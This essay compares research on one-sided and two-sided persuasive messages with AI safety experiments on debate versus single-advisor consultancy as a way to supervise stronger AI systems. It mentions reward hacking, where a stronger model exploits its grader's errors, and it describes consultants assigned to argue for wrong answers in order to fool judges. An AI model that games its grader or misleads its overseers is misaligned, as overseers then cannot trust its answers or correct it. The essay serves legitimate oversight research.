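# Why research on one-sided and two-sided messages may not predict whether AI debate beats a single AI advisor

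## Two lines of research and the prediction that seems to link them

In persuasion research, a message's sidedness is whether it gives only its own case or also discusses the opposing case. Communication researchers have compared the two kinds since the 1940s, starting with a wartime radio experiment. AI safety researchers now make a similar-looking comparison between debate and consultancy. In a debate, two AI systems (or two people standing in for them) argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. In a consultancy, one advisor argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Both fields compare people who hear one case with people who hear something about two, so the older and larger body of work looks as if it could predict results in the newer one.

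### Whether a persuader should mention the other side

Sidedness research starts from the position of someone who already knows what the audience should conclude. A health agency wants people to give blood, or a candidate wants votes, and each has to decide whether to mention the reasons against. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, treat this as one of thirty choices facing the writer of a persuasive message, along with others such as whether to tell a story or make a joke. Experimenters typically write two versions of a message, show them to different people, and measure which version moves its readers' beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour further toward the position it advocates. The result is a difference between two versions, and O'Keefe and Hoeken warn against reading it as a measure of how well persuasion works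 in general, since two very effective messages can have nearly the same effect.

Suppose a resident wants her town to close the high street to cars on Saturdays. She could write any of these:

- A one-sided message, which gives only the arguments for her position: "Close the high street to cars on Saturdays. Children could walk there safely, and the cafés could put tables outside."
- A nonrefutational two-sided message, which mentions opposing arguments without answering them: "Close the high street to cars on Saturdays. Some shopkeepers fear losing customers who drive. But children could walk there safely, and the cafés could put tables outside."
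- A refutational two-sided message, which mentions opposing arguments and answers them: "Close the high street to cars on Saturdays. Some shopkeepers fear losing customers who drive, but the car park behind the library is two minutes away and half empty at weekends. Children could walk there safely, and the cafés could put tables outside."

All three advocate closing the street, so an even-handed briefing that set out both cases and left the decision to the reader would not be any of them.

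### Judges who know less than the system they judge

The AI safety question concerns someone who does not know the answer and has to rely on a system that might. Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score the model's outputs and training pushes the model toward whatever scores well. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, the same training produces models that merely sound truthful. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a reader who does not understand the science cannot usefully grade.

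This can go wrong even if the system has no intent to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best, and could still give answers that are plausible but wrong. Replacing the human rater with an AI does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider a model from one generation grading the training of its stronger successor. The successor can learn reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader's systematic errors so that its reward goes up while its answers get worse.

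Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The supervisor, called the judge, is the person or weaker AI model that gives the verdict. Most proposals use AI to help the judge, but that help may be no more trustworthy than what is being judged.

### The original debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed to get around this by having two AI agents debate each other. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning.

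"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents advising a judge on where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there might choose it. The first agent then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not thought of. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow the one line of argument they think will settle the decision, rather than listing every consideration about beaches and weather. The exchange ends when one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

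The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a lying agent will tend to lose to an opponent who points out the lie, and training should push both agents toward telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast checking procedure $H$. On its own, $H$ can settle a question $q$ only by computing $H(q)$. If a single agent may supply a supporting argument $x$, the procedure can settle questions of the form

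$$\exists x\, H(q, x),$$

meaning that some argument exists which makes the checker accept. An opponent who replies with $y$ changes this to

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q, x, y),$$

meaning that some argument exists which makes the checker accept whatever the reply. The checker does not search through all possible replies. It sees one, and relies on the opponent to have picked the most damaging. Each further round adds another alternation, and with enough rounds the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A single agent reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. All of this assumes optimal play and a judge who carries out the final check correctly, which is a lot to assume about people.

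In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experiments usually remove this choice, as Irving and colleagues did in their own first test. They reasoned that if an honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. Removing the choice is also practical, because human debaters may both prefer to tell the truth, leaving nothing to judge.

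### A debate, step by step

Michael and colleagues give the fullest account of the procedure. They used skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future AI. Each question was about a short science-fiction story and had two candidate answers, one of them correct. Only the debaters could read the story, which created the gap in knowledge between them and the judge.

1. The experimenters randomly assign one answer to debater A and the other to debater B.
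2. The judge reads the question and gives a starting probability for each answer.
3. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
4. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns. The judge can ask questions, explain how the evidence looks so far, or demand proof of a particular point, and gives updated probabilities that the debaters can see. A debater's turn runs to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotation from the story, highlighted so that the judge knows it is genuine.
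5. The judge decides when to stop. The probabilities at that moment are the verdict.

A scoring rule gives the judge a reason to report honest probabilities and limit how often they continue. The judge's score is $\log_2(p) - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who continues twice scores about −0.25 by ending at 90% on the correct answer and about −3.4 by ending at 90% on the wrong one. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, whether or not the answer is true.

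Later experiments vary the details. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, have AI debaters write simultaneously in each of three rounds. The judge reads only the finished transcript in their standard version, but can comment after each round in what they call interactive debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, choose judges who already hold views about COVID-19, let them question the debaters, and record their verdicts before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also record the judge's belief before and after, but use scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people.

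### A consultancy, step by step

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate and changed as little else as they could. The judge still sees the question and both candidate answers. A single expert, the consultant, is assigned either the correct answer or the wrong one to defend, each with 50% probability, and the judge does not know which. The judge and consultant then take turns until the judge ends the exchange. The consultant's length limits are double a debater's, so that a round contains the same amount of argument and quotation in both procedures. Khan and colleagues also double the word limit, allowing a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150.

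So the judge of a consultancy can press the consultant on a weak point or ask for the case for the other answer. The judge of a debate cannot do this in the standard design of Khan and colleagues or in the design of Carro and colleagues. But no one in a consultancy has a reason to argue well for the other answer when the judge asks.

Experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, partly to make the comparison with debate fair. A debate always contains one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge with no other information starts at even odds. If the consultant were always right, a judge who simply agreed would score 100%, and the experiment wouldn't measure how well people judge. With the 50/50 assignment, that judge scores 50%, the same as guessing.

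The other reason is that Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. A rater who cannot check a model's output is in effect listening to one expert of unknown honesty, and a consultant assigned the wrong answer represents the case where that expert is dishonest. Michael and colleagues note that a real model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure outside the laboratory, wherever a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

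However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that assigning the consultant an answer to defend probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat. They therefore add open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, and open debate, in which one debater gets the same choice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops the requirement to argue for false answers from consultancy altogether, so consultancy's handicap is the lack of a critic.

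These comparisons measure the debate advantage, which is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under consultancy on the same kind of question. Consultancy accuracy is the average across two assignments, one where the consultant defends the truth and one where the consultant defends a falsehood. In a hypothetical example, if judges are right 90% of the time under the first assignment and 50% of the time under the second, consultancy accuracy is 70%. If the same judges reach 80% with debates, the debate advantage is 10 percentage points.

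### The tempting inference and what it assumes

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that debate depends on how well people judge, and directs readers in passing to work on bias and persuasion in psychology, communication science and neuroscience. Someone who followed that pointer to the research on sidedness could easily arrive at this argument:

Audiences respond better to messages that deal with both sides than to messages that give only one. A debate shows the judge both sides, while a single advisor shows only one, so judges should do better with a debate.

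This inference would be convenient if it worked, because debate experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, and the message experiments already exist. Debate could also beat a single advisor for reasons unrelated to sidedness. Irving and colleagues, for example, expect debate to work because an opponent has an incentive to find the flaw in a false argument. A fault in the inference would therefore make message research weaker evidence about the debate advantage than it seems, but would not count against debate itself. Depending on the fault, message research might make the advantage look too large or too small, or have no bearing on it.

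The inference needs at least four things to be true:

- Dealing with both sides does help, by enough and consistently enough to support a forecast. The two-sided form that helps would also have to be the one that debate resembles, since mentioning an objection and answering it are different things to do.
- A debate is a kind of two-sided message and a consultancy is a kind of one-sided message. The resident in the example writes every word of her two-sided leaflet, including the shopkeepers' objection. In a debate the shopkeepers would write their own, and would get to reply to her remark about the car park. A consultant, for that matter, is free to raise and answer objections, and the judge can ask for them.
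- Responding better to a message is the same as judging more accurately. The resident succeeds if readers come to agree with her. When a consultant is defending the wrong answer, agreement is exactly the failure that the experiment is trying to detect.
- Findings about people's ordinary, mostly sincere arguments carry over to arguments by AI systems that may be deceptive. A consultant on the wrong side has to make a false answer look true, often with evidence that the judge cannot see except in the pieces the consultant chooses to show.

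## What experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages found

The wartime radio experiment began with a dispute among producers of US Army orientation programmes over whether a programme should include opposing arguments when most of the evidence supports its main point. Some thought including them would only raise doubts. Others thought it was fairer to the audience, and argued that soldiers who disagreed would otherwise spend the broadcast rehearsing their own arguments and resenting the omission. In April 1945, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists who studied Army programmes for the War Department, tried both approaches on soldiers. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints their account.

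### The radio experiment of April 1945

The Army worried that hopes of an early end to the war were hurting morale, and it wanted troops to understand how much fighting remained. Both test programmes were recorded radio commentaries that concluded the war with Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The forecast was wrong, since Japan surrendered in August 1945.

The one-sided programme ran for about fifteen minutes and covered the distances and supply problems in the Pacific, Japan's resources and stockpiles, the large part of the Japanese army that American troops had not yet met, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided programme presented all of this identically and added about four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses, such as US naval superiority, Japan's shipping losses and the growing air war. The writers placed each of these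 points where it was relevant rather than in a separate block.

The two-sided programme argued, in effect, that the job would be hard even allowing for American advantages. It did not give the two cases equal space or present the strongest case for a short war. Researchers had not yet distinguished refutational from nonrefutational messages, and the programme fits neither category neatly because it outweighed the opposing points without answering them one by one.

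In the first week of April, the men of eight quartermaster training companies filled out what looked like a general War Department opinion survey. The next week, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme at its regular orientation meeting, another heard the two-sided programme, and a third, the control group, heard neither. All the men then answered a second questionnaire. So that nobody would suspect an experiment, the researchers told the men who had heard a programme that they wanted opinions about it, and told the control platoons that they wanted opinions about orientation meetings. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's two sets of answers using details like his date of birth and years of schooling. The units were at only about 70% strength on each occasion, which left 625 men with usable pairs of questionnaires, 214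 for each programme and 197 in the control group.

The researchers' main question was how long each man thought the Pacific war would last after victory in Europe. They counted a shift of half a year or more as a change. For each group, they calculated the net change by subtracting the percentage of men who shortened their estimates from the percentage who lengthened them. They then subtracted the control group's net change, because a week of war news could shift opinions without any programme. For example, if 60% of a group lengthened their estimates, 15% shortened them, and the control group had a net change of 5%, the programme's net effect would be 40%.

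Among men who had expected a war of less than two years, and so disagreed with the commentator, the net effect was 36% for the one-sided programme and 48% for the two-sided one. Among men who had already expected at least two years, it was 52% for the one-sided programme and 23% for the two-sided one. About three in four men initially disagreed, which makes the overall net effects almost equal, at roughly 40% for the one-sided programme and 42% for the two-sided one.

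Education seemed to matter too. The two-sided programme did better among men who had finished high school and worse among those who had not. The researchers also split the men by education and starting opinion together:

| Group of soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school (all) | 46% | 31% | −15 |
| Finished high school (all) | 35% | 49% | +14 |
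| Did not finish, expected a shorter war | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Did not finish, already agreed | 64% | −3% | −67 |
| Finished, expected a shorter war | 30% | 44% | +14 |
| Finished, already agreed | 39% | 54% | +15 |

The two-sided programme did better in three of the four smallest groups, and worse only among men who had not finished high school and already agreed with the commentator. Hovland and his colleagues warned that some of these groups were very small and their results unstable. They gave no count for this one, but their other figures imply only about thirty men per programme. They calculated that a gap as large as 67 points would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. That calculation treats the men as independent of each other, although they were assigned to programmes by platoon and listened together. It also doesn't adjust for the number of groups compared.

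Textbooks have often followed the pattern in the larger groups and advised using one-sided messages for people who already agree and two-sided messages for people who do not. The results for high-school graduates in this experiment do not support the first half of that advice. The evidence for the second half is only slightly stronger. About 150 men per programme had expected a shorter war, and by a rough calculation the 12-point gap among them is about twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

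### The missing argument about Russia

Hovland and his colleagues had expected soldiers to find the two-sided programme more complete and impartial, but 54% of its listeners said it did a good job of giving the facts, against 61% for the one-sided programme. The likely reason was that neither programme could include a position on whether Russia would join the war against Japan, so both left the subject out. Less than a week before the broadcasts, Russia had announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan.

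When the questionnaire asked what important topics the programme had left out, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided programme answered Russian help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided programme. The omission lowered ratings of the two-sided programme most among men who had expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Russian help. Only 37% of them said it did a good job with the facts, compared with 53% of similar men who heard the one-sided programme. Among men who had expected a short war but were not counting on Russian help, the figures were 61% for the two-sided programme and 56% for the one-sided programme.

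Opinions about the war followed the same pattern. Among men who expected a short war, the two-sided programme's net effect was 16 points higher than the one-sided programme's for those not counting on Russia (52% to 36%), but only 7 points higher for those who were (43% to 36%). An earlier trial with 347 infantry reinforcements gives the explanation some support, because listeners in March, when Russia was less in the news, rated the two-sided programme as more complete.

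The researchers concluded that a programme that appears to cover both sides leads listeners to expect completeness, and that it can backfire if it omits an important argument they already know. Listeners forgive such an omission more easily in a plainly one-sided programme, because they take it as the case for one position. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, describes later work by Donald Thistlethwaite and Joseph Kamenetsky that qualifies this. They too found that omitting well-known opposing facts weakened a message, but introducing opposing facts the audience had not known also reduced attitude change. So a persuader gains from mentioning objections that listeners would have thought of anyway, and may lose by supplying new ones.

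### Resistance to arguments heard later

The 1945 soldiers answered the second questionnaire straight after the programme, before anyone could argue with them. Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an experiment in 1953 that added an opposing message. As Cohen describes it, people heard a one-sided or two-sided message arguing that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of each group heard a message arguing the opposite, and then everyone gave their opinions again.

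The two original messages worked equally well on people who had not heard the opposing message. People who had heard it held on to the position better if they had started with the two-sided message. Based on this and the 1945 experiment, Hovland, Janis and Harold Kelley recommended a two-sided message if the audience starts out opposed or will hear the other side later, and a one-sided message if the audience already agrees and will not hear the other side.

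The opposing message added some new material but mostly elaborated arguments that the two-sided group had already heard. The experiment alone therefore cannot show whether those people had become better at resisting argument in general or had only been prepared for these particular points. The psychologist Leon Festinger suggested another possible explanation: a two-sided message makes a topic seem controversial, which gets people talking about it. A week of conversation with friends, rather than the message itself, might then have made their opinions harder to change.

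William McGuire developed the first idea into inoculation theory in the early 1960s. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* explains that a weakened attack on a belief prompts people to build defences without changing their minds, much as the weakened virus in a vaccine prompts the body to make antibodies. An inoculation message usually warns people that someone will challenge their view, then presents an opposing argument and refutes it.

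McGuire (1961) compared this refutational defence with a supportive defence, which gives people only further reasons for what they already believe. He predicted that supportive arguments would not help much on their own, because people pay little attention to reasons for something that seems obvious, but would add to the protection if people also saw their belief attacked. Later researchers have tested whether the protection extends beyond the specific arguments a message refutes. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* reports that it does, although some studies find stronger resistance when the later attack uses the arguments the message refuted.

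These experiments are closer to debate than the 1945 one, because the audience eventually hears from an opponent. But in them, a message succeeds if the opponent then fails to change anyone's mind. A debate judge inoculated by the first speaker would be less responsive to the second, and so more likely to decide wrongly when the second speaker is right.

### Answering an objection compared with mentioning it

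By the late 1980s there were enough experiments for meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. The usual measure is the effect size $r$, a correlation between which message people received and how far they moved toward its position. It runs from −1 to 1. Below, a positive $r$ means the two-sided message was more persuasive, and zero means the two were equally persuasive.

Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found that refutational two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while nonrefutational ones, which raise objections without answering them, were less persuasive. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had already found the same ranking in a single experiment that compared all three forms using 17 messages.

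Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found the same pattern. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives its averages as .08 across 42 comparisons of refutational with one-sided messages and −.05 across 65 comparisons of nonrefutational with one-sided messages. The agreement is reassuring, but the reviews are not independent because both draw on the same body of earlier experiments.

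An $r$ of .08 is easier to picture as percentages. Suppose that equal numbers of people receive each message, and that half of all of them are persuaded. Under those conditions $r$ is simply the difference between the two success rates, which are

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r}{2}.$$

With $r = .08$, the refutational message persuades 54% of its readers and the one-sided message persuades 46%. With $r = -.05$, the nonrefutational message persuades 47.5% and the one-sided message 52.5%. These percentages are only an illustration, because most experiments measure attitudes on a scale rather than counting the people persuaded. O'Keefe and Hoeken offer another illustration, using a scale like that of IQ scores, where the average is 100 and most people fall between 85 and 115. On such a scale, an $r$ of .10 is a difference of about 3 points, so an $r$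 of .08 is a difference of a little over 2.

An effect this small is hard to detect in one experiment. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an $r$ of .10. For an $r$ of .08, the same calculation gives about 1,200. The median study in their review, which covers many message choices besides sidedness, had 161 participants. If the true effect were .08 in every study, the one-sided message would still come out ahead by chance in roughly one in six studies of that size.

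### Why answering objections might help

Allen's meta-analysis compared two competing explanations. According to the discounting hypothesis, audiences trust a source less if it seems to be hiding an objection they know about, and more if it raises the objection. This predicts that two-sided messages should generally do better than one-sided ones. The soldiers who noticed that Russia was missing reacted somewhat like this, but they discounted the two-sided programme more than the one-sided one.

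The other explanation came from the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. Elaboration is how much people think about the issue while they take in a message. The more they think, the more the quality of the arguments affects them. When they think little, they rely more on cues such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Allen took the model to imply that the audience's starting opinion should determine which message works better. People who disagree are likely to think of objections as they listen, so a message that deals with those objections should help more with them than with people who already agree. Hovland and his colleagues reported the same pattern for the soldiers as a whole.

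Allen's results did not fit that prediction. Persuasiveness depended on whether the message answered the objections, and Allen concluded that the evidence favoured the discounting hypothesis. That seems to overstate the support for the hypothesis. A writer who mentions an objection without answering it has still been open about it, so a simple version of the hypothesis implies that nonrefutational messages should also be more persuasive than one-sided ones, but they are less persuasive.

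O'Keefe's review measured credibility as well as persuasiveness. On topics other than advertising, refutational messages were both more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible, so admitting an objection did not earn trust by itself. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* attributes the loss of persuasiveness to the unanswered objection, which gives the audience a reason to disagree. In advertising, refutational messages made no significant difference to either outcome, though few experiments had tested them there.

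Petty's later experiments with Mengran Xu suggest that the audience's opinions may matter after all. *When people hold morally-based attitudes ...* (Young, 2021) describes the first set, two studies with 375 people in the United States. Participants read a message that opposed their own view on gun control or on whether Nazis should be allowed to speak in high schools. One version gave only arguments for its position, while the other also acknowledged a concern on the reader's side, for example that a Nazi speaker might be "too much" for high school students. Participants then rated how open they were to reconsidering.

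People who read the one-sided version were less open the more their view rested on moral conviction, but this relationship disappeared with the two-sided version. But the acknowledgement had to be respectful. In a follow-up, a message that represented the reader's side with a feeble argument, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises, did no better than a one-sided message.

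*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) extended the finding to strong opinions without a particularly moral basis. Across three studies with 963 people, the two-sided message worked better relative to the one-sided message when people held their attitudes more strongly, for instance with more certainty. The best explanation in the data was that readers appreciated having their view acknowledged. Their evaluation of the source explained less of the effect, which is evidence against discounting as the mechanism here.

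These results do not overturn the meta-analyses. The main outcome was how open people said they were, and someone can feel more open to a position without moving toward it. However, a study about wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic also found a larger effect on what people said they intended to do. The advantage also depends on people already having a strong view, so it is more relevant to the judges Rahman and colleagues recruited, who already held views about COVID-19, than to the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who were asked about a story they had never read.

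A recent experiment on health misinformation fits the older pattern. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu (a different Xu), Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 people in China a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The one-sided correction gave evidence that the vaccine is safe. The refutational correction acknowledged common worries about the vaccine and then answered them. Participants rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine on a scale from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right). The average rating was 5.65 after the refutational correction and 5.34 after the one-sided correction, which works out to an $r$ of about .13.

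The experimenters also varied the label on the correction, attributing it to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to no particular source. People believed the claim more when the correction carried the Commission's label. The refutational version worked better under all three labels, and its advantage did not differ reliably between them. So in this experiment, attributing a message to an AI system did not noticeably change the effect of sidedness. The experiment had no group that saw the false claim without a correction and did not measure anyone's beliefs beforehand, so it can only compare the corrections with each other.

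### How much the next experiment could differ

Averages like .08 and −.05 do not show how much the effect varies between experiments. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed O'Keefe's 107 comparisons with this variation in mind. Across both kinds of two-sided message, they found an average $r$ of −.002, the closest to zero of the thirty message choices they reviewed. The average is this close to zero largely because the gain from refutational messages and the loss from nonrefutational ones cancel out, not because of a lack of data. The comparisons involved 20,111 people, and only one of the other twenty-nine choices had more studies.

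The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from −.035 to .030, so O'Keefe and Hoeken can be fairly sure that the average is small. The 95% prediction interval, which is the range in which the effect in the next similar study is likely to fall, runs from −.277 to .273. Converted as before, this means that at one end the two-sided message would persuade 36% of its readers and the one-sided message 64%, and at the other end the figures are almost exactly reversed. This spread is an estimate of how much the true effect differs between studies, so larger samples would not remove it.

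Researchers usually hope to explain such variation by finding the conditions under which a message works. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for these conditions by calculating separate averages for particular kinds of message or audience, wherever they had at least ten studies. Across all the message choices, 90 of the 93 prediction intervals for a single condition still included effects in both directions, as did 211 of the 214 intervals for two conditions combined. Of those 214 intervals, 28 were for sidedness, so in at least 25 of these combinations the next study could favor either one-sided or two-sided messages.

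O'Keefe and Hoeken allow that researchers may not have tested the right conditions yet. The conditions in their review were mostly features that are easy to code from a published report. How strongly people hold their existing views, which Xu and Petty measured, may be more useful. For now, message research gives debate its most favourable forecast when a debate is treated as a refutational message, for which O'Keefe's average is 54% against 46%. Even then, the next experiment could easily find the opposite.

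## What experiments on debate and consultancy found

Only a few experiments have tested whether debate helps judges reach correct answers. In the two earliest, run by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022 and described by Kenton and colleagues, people argued for one or two turns over hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Later researchers gave debaters more opportunity to reply and compared debate with consultancy, and most found that debate did better. In three of these experiments, human judges were about 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But in one experiment the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, and results with AI judges have been much less consistent.

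### Questions about a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues got the first clearly positive result. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset based on long texts. The researchers kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences of the story, since the honest debater could win those with a single quotation.

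The judges therefore began with almost no information about which answer was correct. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters' quotations could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies and revealed 61% as much of the story, so debate's advantage did not come from showing the judge more of the text.

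Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, which left the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The researchers expect more skilled arguers to make fewer of the honest debaters' mistakes and to be better at obscuring evidence. If so, debate's advantage over consultancy should grow with the arguers' skill.

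More careful judges might also help. Two members of the research team were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. By a rough calculation, the other judges were right in about 81% of theirs.

The same study included sessions in which GPT-4, then one of the strongest AI models, replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultancies, which is no real difference. Compared with the human sessions, accuracy was 6 percentage points lower in debate and 6 points higher in consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was worse than the students both at defending the truth against an opponent and at misleading a judge, which would explain both changes. They add that better prompts might have made GPT-4 a stronger arguer.

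These comparisons are not perfectly controlled. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers did not develop the consultancy procedure until June, and they added the AI debaters partway through. Judges may have improved with practice in the meantime. If they did, less experienced judges would have worsened the results of the human debates, and the 10-point advantage would be an underestimate.

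Khan and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY again, with AI debaters, and got a much better result. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Human judges made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy and were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Debate still did better than consultancy when the researchers excluded low-confidence verdicts, whatever cutoff they used.

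Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguers were. In one method, a model wrote several versions of an argument, and the one that a GPT-4 judge found most convincing was used. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This result fits the error analysis by Michael and colleagues. It may also explain why AI debaters worked here but not in the earlier study, although the two studies also differed in their judges and procedures.

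### Judges who could have answered alone

Hiding a story from the judge creates a convenient but artificial gap in knowledge. An AI system more capable than its supervisor may not only know more facts but also reason better from the same facts. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and all the judges were AI models, ranging from much weaker ones to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

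In the study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It compared less favourably with having the judges answer the questions alone. When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better with debate than without it, but not as well as judges who could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters a small improvement or none, and even that held only if the judge was not too weak.

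A debate advantage therefore does not prove that debate helped. Suppose judges score 70% after consultancy and 80% after debate. If they would also have scored 80% with no advisor, debate added nothing, and the whole 10-point advantage comes from consultants talking them out of correct answers. This is fairly likely when consultants are assigned answers, because half of them argue for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues' experiment avoids most of this problem, because judges who have not read the story can do little better than guess on their own.

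In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies, where the consultant picked its own answer, the judge was just as likely to believe a consultant that had picked wrongly as one that had picked correctly. In open debate, where one debater had the same choice, the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when that debater had picked correctly, and a lot better when it had picked wrongly. So an opponent helps to expose errors even when nobody has told the first speaker to defend a wrong answer, but the opponent also sometimes talks the judge out of a correct answer.

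Kenton and colleagues suggested that their AI judges may have gained so little because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, and weighing up two opposing speakers may be an unfamiliar task. They proposed training models to judge debates and running comparable studies with people.

### Judges who already had an opinion

Rahman and colleagues ran such a study with human judges in the United States who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Each judged several factual claims about the disease with help from either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant.

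Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. The debate advantage was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, because a difference at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if judges' beliefs did not change the effect of debate (p = 0.13).

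Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, which seems to have more to do with their accuracy after consultancy than after debate. The two groups were about equally accurate after debate, but mainstream judges did somewhat worse than sceptical ones after consultancy, although that difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that mainstream judges had more correct beliefs to lose. Their rate of harmful reversals, in which a judge starts with the right answer and ends with the wrong one, was 8.6% with debate and 22.9% with consultancy, which fits this explanation.

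Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges' confidence was justified, using the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of judgments, $p_i$ is the judge's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

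In both conditions, judges' average scores started out slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Debate improved the average from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better), which is slightly better than always answering 50%. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335 and left judges considerably more overconfident than before.

In a second study, on climate change, the debate advantage was only about 4 points. But Rahman and colleagues also changed the comparison by letting the consultants in this study argue for the answer they preferred. A consultant that knows the subject will then be right more than half the time, which makes consultancy harder to beat. The smaller advantage is therefore not evidence that debate works less well on climate claims.

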